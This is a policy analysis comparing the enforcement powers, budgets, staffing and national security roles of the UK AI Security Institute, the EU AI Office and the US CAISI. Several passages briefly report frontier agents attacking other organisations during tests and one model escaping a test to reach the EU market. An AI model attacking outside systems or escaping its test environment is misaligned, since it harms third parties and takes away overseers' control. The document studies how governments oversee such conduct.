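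Embedded evaluators would therefore help government testing most if they could alert AISI or CAISI directly and tell them which models to request. If they replaced government testing, each developer could choose its own examiner. A company can welcome outside scrutiny in general and still turn away a particular government. Anthropic made its pledge eleven days after it released Mythos 5.1 without showing the model to AISI.

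## Power to act on findings, and whether the tester should hold it

Governments can respond to a dangerous finding with advice, with an order to change the model, or by keeping the model off the market. These responses solve different problems, though discussions of whether a tester "has teeth" often treat them as one power. Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives useful help with attacks on hospital networks. A body that can only advise can warn the hospitals the same day and tell the developer what went wrong. An authority that can order changes can make the developer block such requests, if somebody knows how. If nobody does, the authority may have to stop the developer from offering the model, which also takes it away from everyone who uses it harmlessly.

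In the EU, the European Commission holds all three powers and exercises them through the AI Office. AISI and CAISSI can only advise.

### From talks to recall

The AI Act doesn't require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a model goes on sale unless the Commission steps in. Virkkunen was describing a duty of the developers when she said in July 2026, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they enter the EU market.

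The Commission intervenes mainly through Article 93 of the Act. Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the developer can offer commitments during these talks, such as adding a filter or delaying a risky feature. The Commission can then make the commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the rules. Such a settlement is quick, but officials may learn less from it because nobody has to establish exactly what went wrong.

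If talks fail or the office skips them, the Commission can request measures. *Article 93* sets different conditions for different measures. The Commission can tell any provider of a general-purpose model to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model. It can tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the office has tested the model under Article 92 and the test raised "serious and substantiated concern". So an office that never tests a model cannot use this route to order better safeguards, although it can still accept them as a commitment.

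The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the most drastic measure, but the text does not require a test first, only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

A provider that ignores a measure requested by the Commission risks a fine. The Commission cannot change or withdraw the model itself and depends on the company to do it.

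In an emergency, the European Commission can act faster. Its procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allow interim measures before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can use them to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. A company might challenge such an order in court, because neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures and the Commission wrote the procedural rules itself. Even so, this is the only power held by any of the three governments' evaluation bodies, or by the institutions they belong to, that expressly allows them to block a dangerous model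 before release.

### What a fine would cost

Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches. If T is a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine is

F = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies and the fine could reach 15% of turnover. Actual fines may be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made, including those in the Code of Practice.

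Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies, including the leading developers. If the company with €20 billion in turnover doubles its sales the next year, the €600 million maximum is only 1.5% of its current turnover. The 3% maximum is also lower than in other EU digital laws. Christoph gives maximums of 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and 6% under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, which would be €800 million and €1.2 billion for the same company.

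A fine of €600 million might not be enough to make a company withdraw its best model. If the model earned €100 million a month in profit from European customers, it would cover the maximum fine in six months. The Commission would then need a way to keep increasing the penalty. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it sets no rate for them, and it is unclear whether the Commission could impose them.

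The Commission also has plenty of time to act, though this means fines can come late. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends, and each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time in court. A fine for a breach that ended in September 2026 could therefore arrive as late as September 2036, when the model would be obsolete.

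### The steps used by December 2026

By the start of December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the first of these tools, its power to demand information. It had announced no compulsory evaluations, binding commitments, requested measures or fines.

The Commission had threatened stronger action on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

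OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations are also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Later that month three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to follow the requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

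Four months is not long for a new regulator, but there are reasons, apart from any caution, to doubt that the Commission will move quickly to the stronger measures. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing, and the attacks happened during tests. A Commission official answered that the Act does apply once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the EU's courts reject that reading, the Commission may be unable to punish the failures that worry it most. Withdrawal would also have been a poor remedy for these incidents, since a company can take a model off the market and keep testing it.

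Another is political. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) contrasts the Commission's sole enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models with the GDPR, which national authorities enforce. A single enforcer avoids the delays and uneven effort of 27 countries, but it also means that anyone who wants to prevent a fine has only one body to pressure. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Nearly all the companies the AI Office might want to fine for a dangerous frontier model are American.

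### Who can act on British and American findings

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Office applies rules and investigates possible infringements, while the UK's AISI does neither. That was still true in late 2026. If AISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer, ministers and agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, but it has to leave any further action to others.

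Each British regulator covers a sector or a type of harm. The medicines regulator can order an unsafe medical device off the market, including software that diagnoses disease. The Financial Conduct Authority can restrict what a bank does with an AI system. These powers work well when the danger lies in a particular use, but poorly for a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, because no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. Ministers can warn the public, decide what government departments buy and press a developer privately. But no British law on AI lets them block a release, so if the developer ignored them, they would have to ask Parliament for a new law.

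The American centre is closer to an authority that can act, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. These controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners, and the US government used them to restrict Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026. Export controls are powerful but blunt, because they can keep a model from foreign customers while leaving American criminals free to use it, and they do not directly make it safer.

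The Trump administration relies mostly on promises from companies to get models changed. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. At a meeting on implementing it, they agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December and to aim for a first board review by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors would work for the companies. A Senate bill that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September would go further by creating a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the bill's maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost a company about $91 million. That is less than the EU's maximum for a large developer,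 but the penalty would keep growing until the company complied.

### Do developers tell more to a body that cannot punish them?

Those who want to keep testing and regulation apart argue that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them, so a government with a separate tester is better informed. The British record up to the summer of 2026 seems to support this.

Events in spring 2026 look like good evidence for the claim about sharing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to AISI, which cannot fine anyone. The Commission, which was about to gain the power to fine, was still talking to the company in May, and the Commission's spokesman said it was too early to speculate about access, KFGO reported. Anthropic did offer the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which also cannot fine AI developers, according to Pisonero Hernández.

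But AISI also had specialist staff and years of joint work with Anthropic. Thurnherr and colleagues noted that the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations by March 2025. A company sharing a dangerous model would prefer experienced testers, whatever their legal powers. OpenAI faced the same future fines as Anthropic, yet it approached the Commission to offer access, so fear of punishment cannot explain why the two companies behaved differently.

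Companies also share bad news with regulators. Officials quoted by Euronext said OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks before the public knew, only days before the power to fine took effect. The companies had reason to do so, since the law requires developers to report serious incidents. But in November Virkkunen said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press.

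A tester without the power to act on its findings may still not get access to a model. AISI could not have punished Anthropic for anything it might have found in Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic still released the model without showing it to AISI.

A deeper problem with the argument is that companies worry about what the whole government might do with a finding, so it makes little difference which office does the testing if it then shares the results with others. The developer whose lawyers advised against joint risk assessments with the US government was dealing with testers who could not punish it. To make companies more candid, a government would have to promise that the tester will keep some findings from the regulator. The tester would then learn more, but the regulator could not use the withheld findings.

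Officials can also discourage candour without imposing a fine. In October Virkkunen said that developers' warnings about their own systems might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If a developer expects a frank warning to prevent a launch, its next warning will probably be less frank, even though Virkkunen's position sounds reasonable.

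Having no power to punish probably makes informal conversations easier, but there is much less evidence that it brings out findings that could delay a profitable product.

### From sharing to knowledge, and from knowledge to action

Testers usually learn more when developers share more. AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards by using tools and internal details that no outsider had. But even a candid company cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing. To learn of such attacks, a government needs its own tests, reports from victims, or a right to inspect the developer's monitoring records.

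Even if separation gives the tester better knowledge, ministers may not use it. Critics of purely advisory bodies say that findings change little when nobody has to act on them. OpenAI's quick repairs to ChatGPT Agent are evidence against this, since no law required them. But advice seems to work mainly when a fix is easy and the developer wants it anyway, and it is much less reliable when the only remedy is a delay or a withdrawal.

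Power to act on findings can make officials better informed, although a minister can also be well informed and do nothing. An official who must decide whether to order a recall has a reason to read the test report closely and send the testers back with questions, while a minister with no decision to make may never open it. The Commission must also be able to defend its orders in court, which pushes its staff to gather better evidence. But they may gather evidence mainly on whether a company broke a rule, and pay less attention to dangers that no rule covers.

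### Lessons from cars and online platforms

The US road safety agency both crash-tests cars and sets safety standards, which makes it an obvious counterexample to the view that testers should not regulate. Combining the two roles does little to limit what it learns, because it can get most of the information it needs from crash tests and does not depend on manufacturers to be candid.

An AI tester that needs an unreleased model depends on the developer to provide it. The car safety agency also has an agreed test to build its standards on, whereas AI agents still have no standard safety test, according to the Associated Press. An order to withdraw a model after a disputed test would be much harder to defend than a rule about seat belts. However, a closed model is easier to withdraw than a car, because the company can switch off access for every customer, while a car maker has to get each vehicle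 back to a garage. This does not apply to open-weight models.

The EU's supervision of large online platforms is a closer comparison, since the Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act's risk-management rules began to apply to these platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still made platforms take compliance more seriously. Judging by this precedent, the AI Office may still use its stronger powers despite its slow start.

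The Digital Services Act also separates the examiner from the enforcer. Each year the platforms publish assessments of the risks they create, and outside auditors judge their compliance. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the pornography site Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, and that its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The auditor's finding did not change the company's policy, as critics of advisory bodies would predict. Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports do not show whether companies are keeping users safe. They measure performance against the risks listed in the law, so a regulator could read all of them and still miss a new danger.

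The comparison with platforms fails because frontier models change faster and are harder for outsiders to examine. A yearly report is tolerable for a social network that changes gradually, but several generations of frontier models may appear between reports. Researchers, journalists and parents can see much of what happens on a platform, whereas nobody outside the developer can see an unreleased model without permission or a legal order. Christoph adds that the platform team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases, neither of which the AI Office has.

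### Which findings should reach the regulator

In the EU, a developer has to assume that the Commission may act on anything its testers see. The House bill on the US centre would instead stop regulators from using what a developer shares with the centre.

A government could choose an arrangement in between, where the tester keeps ordinary findings confidential and helps the developer fix them, but must report a short list of severe ones to an authority that can act. The list might include a model that can take over a defended corporate network without human help, or one that gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Developers would know in advance which findings the tester had to report. They would have an incentive to hide those findings, so the tester would have to run the relevant tests itself rather than rely on the company's results.

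The United States could set this up without moving the centre, because the officials who administer export controls work in the same department, but they would still lack the power to order changes to a model. It would be harder in Britain. AISI can send its most serious findings to ministers, and probably already does, but no one in the British government has the legal power to make a developer fix the model.

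## Budgets and staff

An evaluation body needs specialists to design and run tests, computing power and, for the most sensitive work, facilities secured against foreign spies. AISI has by far the largest team devoted to frontier models. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but only about 35 of its staff work on the most capable models. The American centre appears to have the smallest budget of the three, although most of the leading developers are based in the US.

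### The American centre's $10 million

In fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), Congress gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute. It cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12% at the same time, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte asked for a further $10 million, which Congress did not grant.

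For fiscal 2025, Congress extended the previous year's spending. Egan and colleagues report that for fiscal 2026, President Trump proposed cutting NIST's budget by almost a third, while the Senate's version would have raised it slightly and included $6 million for CAISI. CAISI eventually received $10 million again, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Because that sum has stayed the same for three years, its value has fallen slightly after inflation.

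The centre also has $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to update their computer systems. In practice the award is closer to a loan, because agencies usually have to repay the fund in full over five years. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) describes it as an investment, and Stevens called it a one-time grant. By 1 November 2025 the fund had transferred almost 60% of the money to NIST, and NIST had repaid 20%. Egan and colleagues could not establish which account the repayments came from. If they came out of the centre's own budget, repaying $10 million over five years would take $2 million a year, a fifth of what Congress provides.

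### Finding the AI Office in the EU budget

The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital department, gets its money from several lines of the EU budget, so there is no single official figure for its cost. Euronews (2024) reported that in February 2024 the Commission told member states it did not expect any additional financing for the office within the EU's 2021–27 budget. The Commission planned to recruit 80 people and transfer 20 from its other departments. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites a figure of €46.5 million for the office from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. It is unclear how many years this covers, so it is hard to compare with an annual budget.

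The most detailed official figures cover only the tasks that the Digital Omnibus added. In the financial statement attached to its November 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that these tasks would cost about €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027 and require 53 full-time posts. The final law may have changed these estimates. The statement lists three budget lines: AI within the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology (02 04 03); that programme's support costs (02 01 30 01); and the Commission's administrative spending (20 02 06).

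Judging by the statement, the office's wider remit would probably take few model testers away from frontier models. The office would fill 15 of the 53 posts with existing staff, although the Commission described these staff as already "fully allocated" to the AI Act. Seven of the 15 would have legal, procedural, IT or administrative profiles, three would run a test environment for companies from 2028, and five would be permanent officials whose skills the statement does not describe. The larger risk is that the office fails to recruit the other 38 people and has to move testers to fill those posts.

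Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff at the European AI Office in December 2024, around 30 of whom were implementing the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). The office had more than 100 staff by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and about 145 by August 2026.

Many of the AI Office's staff do not work on supervision. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good", which largely promote AI. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 people worked in the AI Safety unit and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36. Dagens PS cites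 an estimate of 35 by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. The counts may differ because only some include managers and support staff.

### AISI and the three bodies side by side

AISI began with £100 million, more than double the figure for the AI Office, but this was initial funding rather than an annual budget. Press comparisons with the American centre imply that its current budget is roughly $80–90 million a year. In August 2025 AISI said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles. It has since reported more than 100 technical staff.

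| Body | Figure | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £100 million | Initial funding | 2023 | Transformer |
| AISI | about $80–90 million a year | Annual budget, inferred from press comparisons | 2026 | Transformer; Associated Press |
| AISI | about 250 people | All staff | August 2025 | Transformer, citing AISI |
| AISI | over 100 people | Technical staff | September 2025 or later | AISI (official) |
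| AI Office | €46.5 million | Think tank's figure for its funding, period unclear | Reported in 2025 | Transformer |
| AI Office | €4.1 million, then €7.7 million | Estimated cost of tasks added by the Digital Omnibus | 2026 and 2027 | Council of the EU (official) |
| AI Office | about 145 people | All staff | August 2026 | Dagens PS, citing a Commission official |
| AI Office | over 40 people | AI Safety unit | June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández, citing an official reply |
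| American centre | $10 million a year | Money from Congress | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | FedScoop |
| American centre | $10 million in total | Technology Modernization Fund loan | Awarded July 2024 | Egan and colleagues |
| American centre | fewer than about 80 people | All staff, inferred from a comparison with AISI | 2026 | Transformer |

AISI has 250 staff and the AI Office has 145, but these totals understate the difference because AISI's staff work mainly on advanced AI, while most of the AI Office's staff do not. AISI is about six times as large as the AI Office's AI Safety unit, though that ratio probably overstates the difference, since AISI's total includes its policy and operations teams. AISI's technical staff alone outnumber the whole AI Safety unit by at least two to one.

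Published comparisons of the British and American budgets also need care. In mid-2026 Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's. In November the Associated Press reported that the American centre received about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. AISI had not suddenly become richer. Transformer counted half of the Technology Modernization Fund loan as American funding for the year, which made $15 million, while the Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress. If "almost six" means about 5.9, the British budget works out as

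Transformer: 5.9 × $15 million ≈ $88 million

Associated Press: 8 × $10 million = $80 million

The two British figures differ by about 10%, which rounding or exchange rates could explain. Transformer's ratio would be 8.8 without the loan, and the Associated Press's would be 5.3 if the loan were included.

The eightfold comparison better reflects what the American centre can afford in the long run, because NIST has to repay the loan. The sixfold comparison is closer to what the centre could spend in 2026, but it may slightly overstate that amount. NIST had received almost 60% of the loan by 1 November 2025, which left only a little over $4 million for the rest of the fiscal year.

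### What the money buys

Egan and colleagues drew up a budget of $59.2 million a year for an adequately funded CAISI. It would spend $34.2 million on 100 employees, $20 million on contractors, grants, events and travel, and $5 million on computing power. They assumed an average salary of $190,000, just under the top of the federal government's main pay scale, and added 80% for benefits and overheads:

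$190,000 × 1.8 = $342,000 per employee

At that cost per employee, the $10 million from Congress would cover 29 staff and nothing else. If the centre split the money in the same proportions as the full budget, it could afford about 17 employees and $845,000 of computing power. The centre probably has more staff than this, so either its employees cost less or some are paid from other budgets.

Even among the 100 employees in the plan, only 55 would study models: ten specialists each in cyberattacks, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence in models, five in other risks from foreign adversaries, and 20 general evaluators. Another ten would protect information. The rest would lead the centre, handle legal and administrative work, or deal with companies and other agencies.

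Computing power can quickly use up a small budget. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on it for a single mathematics benchmark in 2026. If the American centre spent nothing on staff, $10 million would pay for about 45 exercises on that scale, and $845,000 would pay for fewer than four. A government tester has to cover several kinds of danger for every important model and repeat each test several times. However, many tests are cheaper than Epoch AI's, and a developer may let testers use its model for free.

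AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate a model's skill at cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded tester may therefore report that a model is safe when a well-funded criminal could use it to break into a network.

Secure facilities are a separate expense. Some tests require the model's weights, and some involve secrets such as the design of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an air-gapped facility, disconnected from outside networks, for an enlarged American centre. It would meet Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights from hostile states. The memo argues that without a secure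 facility, the centre could not hold a frontier model's weights safely enough, because the risk of theft would be unacceptable. It suggests 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's computers.

Egan and colleagues' plan allots $20 million to contractors, grants, events and travel, but does not specify the contractors' share. Contractors can supply rare skills that a tester needs for only a few weeks. Using them also avoids the limits of government pay scales, since a private firm can pay its experts market rates and include the cost in its bill.

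### Why hiring is difficult

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Technical staff at the top AI companies can receive more than $1 million a year, over five times the salary in Egan and colleagues' plan.

The AI Office pays even less. Its job advertisements in 2025 listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped shape the AI Act, said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave the office little room to raise an offer for an exceptional candidate. In its estimates for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission budgeted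 about €4.9 million in 2027 for 48 contract agents and experts on loan from national governments, or roughly €101,000 each.

AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates. It can also employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, while the AI Office can hire only EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

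The office in Brussels may also have to consider the balance between member states when it hires. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, criticises it for hiring in proportion to countries' size. Baneth doubts that any formal rule requires this and suspects an unspoken political preference for a mix of nationalities. Either way, the best candidate may lose out to someone from an under-represented country.

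Security clearance also limits whom the British and American bodies can hire. Governments normally let only vetted people see secrets about weapons, and vetting can take months and is difficult for foreigners to pass. AISI opens "many" technical roles to other nationalities, but these may not include roles that need clearance. A foreign researcher could test ordinary safeguards but might not be able to join an assessment that used classified information.

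Slow recruitment adds to the staffing problems caused by low pay. The AI Office takes several months to hire someone, and applicants accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160 if nobody left, but in August 2026 it had about 145.

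In autumn 2025 the office still had no head of its AI Safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The rules for general-purpose models had already begun to apply, so companies were asking how to comply before the office had hired the people who should have settled the difficult technical questions.

At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. This fits the view that AISI is a more attractive employer, but two departures are weak evidence, and some people moved the other way, including Friederike Grosse-Holz. The AI Office also recruited Simon Möller from Google. The Associated Press reported departures from the American centre too, but gave no number.

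The American centre has also kept some excellent people on government pay. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Specialists will evidently accept a large pay cut for work they consider important, and Grimm says they are attracted by a clear mission, good pay and fast hiring. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, says the institute avoided much of the usual bureaucracy and could act like a start-up within government. The AI Office can offer important work too, but candidates may not be able to wait half a year for an answer.

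### Short tours of duty

Kratsios wants the American centre to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in government. More specialists might accept a government salary for two years than for a whole career. They would also bring recent knowledge of how companies build and test models, which permanent officials gradually lose.

But a centre that relies on short tours has to hire constantly. If it has 40 technical posts and each person stays for two years, it must replace 20 people a year. If each newcomer needs three months to become fully useful, the centre loses five person-years of work annually, an eighth of its capacity. If each post also stands empty for three months before it is refilled, the loss roughly doubles, to about a quarter. Short tours therefore work much better for an organisation that can hire in weeks than for one that takes as long as the AI Office.

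Frequent turnover also makes it harder to compare models over time. Someone who has tested three generations of a company's models may notice a change that a newcomer would miss. A sensible centre would probably bring in people with current industry experience for short terms and keep a smaller permanent staff to maintain the tests and records.

### How much more the American centre might need

H.R. 9363, the House bill that would put the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year. According to Transformer, this was the most it could authorise, because a House rule bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told Kratsios that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

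Accounts differ on why that sum is not in the bill. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment in committee and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer's sources blamed the ceiling. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, so Democratic opposition was not the obstacle.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the $20 million to let the centre continue its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Based on Egan and colleagues' cost figures, the centre could employ about 34 people and spend $1.7 million on computing power. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million but also require the centre to license private auditors, so not all of that money would go to testing.

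The plan in the Federation of American Scientists' memo would cost more, at an estimated $67–155 million a year to run an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, plus $155–275 million to set it up. The centre would test frontier models, research ways to make them more reliable and give the president emergency warnings. To attract staff, the memo proposes special hiring powers, higher pay grades and retention bonuses. It also recommends that planning for the secure facility begin immediately, even if the government does not need the full capacity at once, because highly secure computing has a long lead time.

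The memo also proposes a five-year authorisation, with a review by Congress's audit office after three years. That would give Congress a chance to stop funding the centre if it produced little.

All these estimates come from people who want a larger centre, and the memo's range is so wide that it can only be a rough guide. AISI is a useful comparison because it is a working institute with no regulatory duties. Its budget is about $80–90 million, so $60–100 million is a plausible budget for a strong testing body. The existing $10 million is enough for a small team that does a few things well.

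### More supervisors in Brussels, and who might pay

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its future enforcement duties. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Voss had asked for 200 people to implement the AI Act as early as 2025. His figure covers legal compliance as well as safety, so the two proposals differ less than their totals do.

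To meet Pour Demain's target of 160 supervisors in four years, up from about 40, the office would have to add 30 a year. The whole office grew by about 60 people between December 2024 and August 2026, or 36 a year, so at that pace it could meet the target only if nearly all the new staff supervised models. The Digital Omnibus estimates work out at about €146,000 per post in 2027, including other expenses. At that rate, 120 more supervisors would cost roughly €17.5 million a year, which is small by EU standards. The office would have to pay considerably more to compete for the best specialists.

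The companies under supervision could pay instead. The Digital Omnibus proposal would let the Commission charge providers of certain high-risk AI systems for the assessments those systems must pass before sale. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission already charges very large online platforms an annual fee for their supervision. A similar fee would make frontier developers pay for monitoring the risks they create, and the office's income could grow with the industry. If about ten companies shared the cost of 160 supervisors, each would pay around €2.3 million a year, which is roughly 0.01% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

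The platform fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's annual profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A developer can spend so much on computing power that it makes no profit, even as its models become more dangerous, so a fee based on turnover or computing power would be more reliable. A fee would also leave the Commission's pay grades unchanged, so even a well-funded office might be unable to offer a cybersecurity expert a competitive salary.

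A regulator paid by companies might go easy on them. This risk is fairly small if the law sets the fee and a company cannot withhold it, but it is greater if contributions are voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests that partnerships with technology companies could cover some of the American centre's costs. A company that disliked a test result could then withdraw its money as well as its models.

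### Whether more money would bring more influence

Transformer argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the American centre the authority to do its job, because nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to listen to it. The centre's technical team was among the strongest in Washington in 2026, yet it had little effect on decisions about the most important models. More money would let the centre test more models more thoroughly, but it would still need somebody willing to use the results.

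AISI has no power over developers either, but it is better funded and more influential. Its influence may owe more to its close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence agencies than to its budget. That influence may even have come before the money, because ministers are more likely to fund a body whose advice they already use. Similarly, the Associated Press reported that some people in Washington hoped that bringing the centre's officials closer to President Trump might win it more money.

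More funding can still help an evaluation body gain influence. Egan and colleagues' plan allocates $3.4 million for ten people to deal with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. These staff could learn which decisions were coming up and explain test results to the responsible officials before they decided. A centre with 17 employees can hardly spare anyone for this. Better testing also helps a body's reputation, since officials have more reason to consult testers who regularly find dangers that others miss.

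The objection is much weaker in the EU, where the AI Office can already act on its findings. It can use some of its powers only after an evaluation, so each additional tester makes those powers easier to use. An extra €17.5 million a year would therefore probably achieve more in Brussels than in Washington, if the office could find 120 people to hire.

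## National security work: excluded, included or bypassed

EU law keeps the AI Office out of defence and intelligence, while AISI works closely with Britain's intelligence and cyber agencies. The American centre had a leading role in testing models for security risks until June 2026, when President Trump handed part of that work to other agencies. The most important of these is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's secret networks.

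### What EU law excludes

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". In line with the treaty, the AI Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security or apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)).

The AI Office may examine whether a model helps with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, because the exclusion depends on what an AI system is for, not on the subject of a test. A model that any business can buy is not exclusively military, even if an army buys it too. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to assessing the same dangers.

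Suppose a company sells one model to banks, hospitals and an army. The AI Office can test that model's hacking capabilities and demand the company's own test results. If the company then builds a separate system solely to help the army choose targets, the EU AI Act does not cover that system. If the army later lends the system to a civilian agency to process tax returns, the Act applies to it.

The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that national security does not exempt companies from EU law altogether. In 2020 it considered a British law that made telecoms companies pass customers' data to the intelligence agencies. The British government argued that EU privacy rules did not apply because the purpose was national security. The court held that they did apply, because the law imposed duties on private companies. By similar reasoning, a developer probably could not refuse to answer the AI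 Office's questions about hacking on the grounds that it is a security matter.

### What the AI Office has to do without

The exclusion still considerably weakens the AI Office. It has no intelligence agency to tell it which hospital networks foreign hackers have already entered, which software flaws a government has discovered and kept secret, or what is holding up a hostile weapons programme. The office could establish that a model can take over a mock corporate network, but without such information it would struggle to judge whether the model gives a foreign military any capability its hackers lack.

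The office also has no direct way to influence defence decisions. National governments decide how to protect military networks and what their intelligence services look for, while the office belongs to the Commission's digital department. It can inform member states through the AI Board, but the board exists to help apply the AI Act, so a warning might need to pass through a regulator and a ministry before reaching anyone responsible for defence. The office also learns little about how European armed forces use AI, so it might never hear of a serious failure there.

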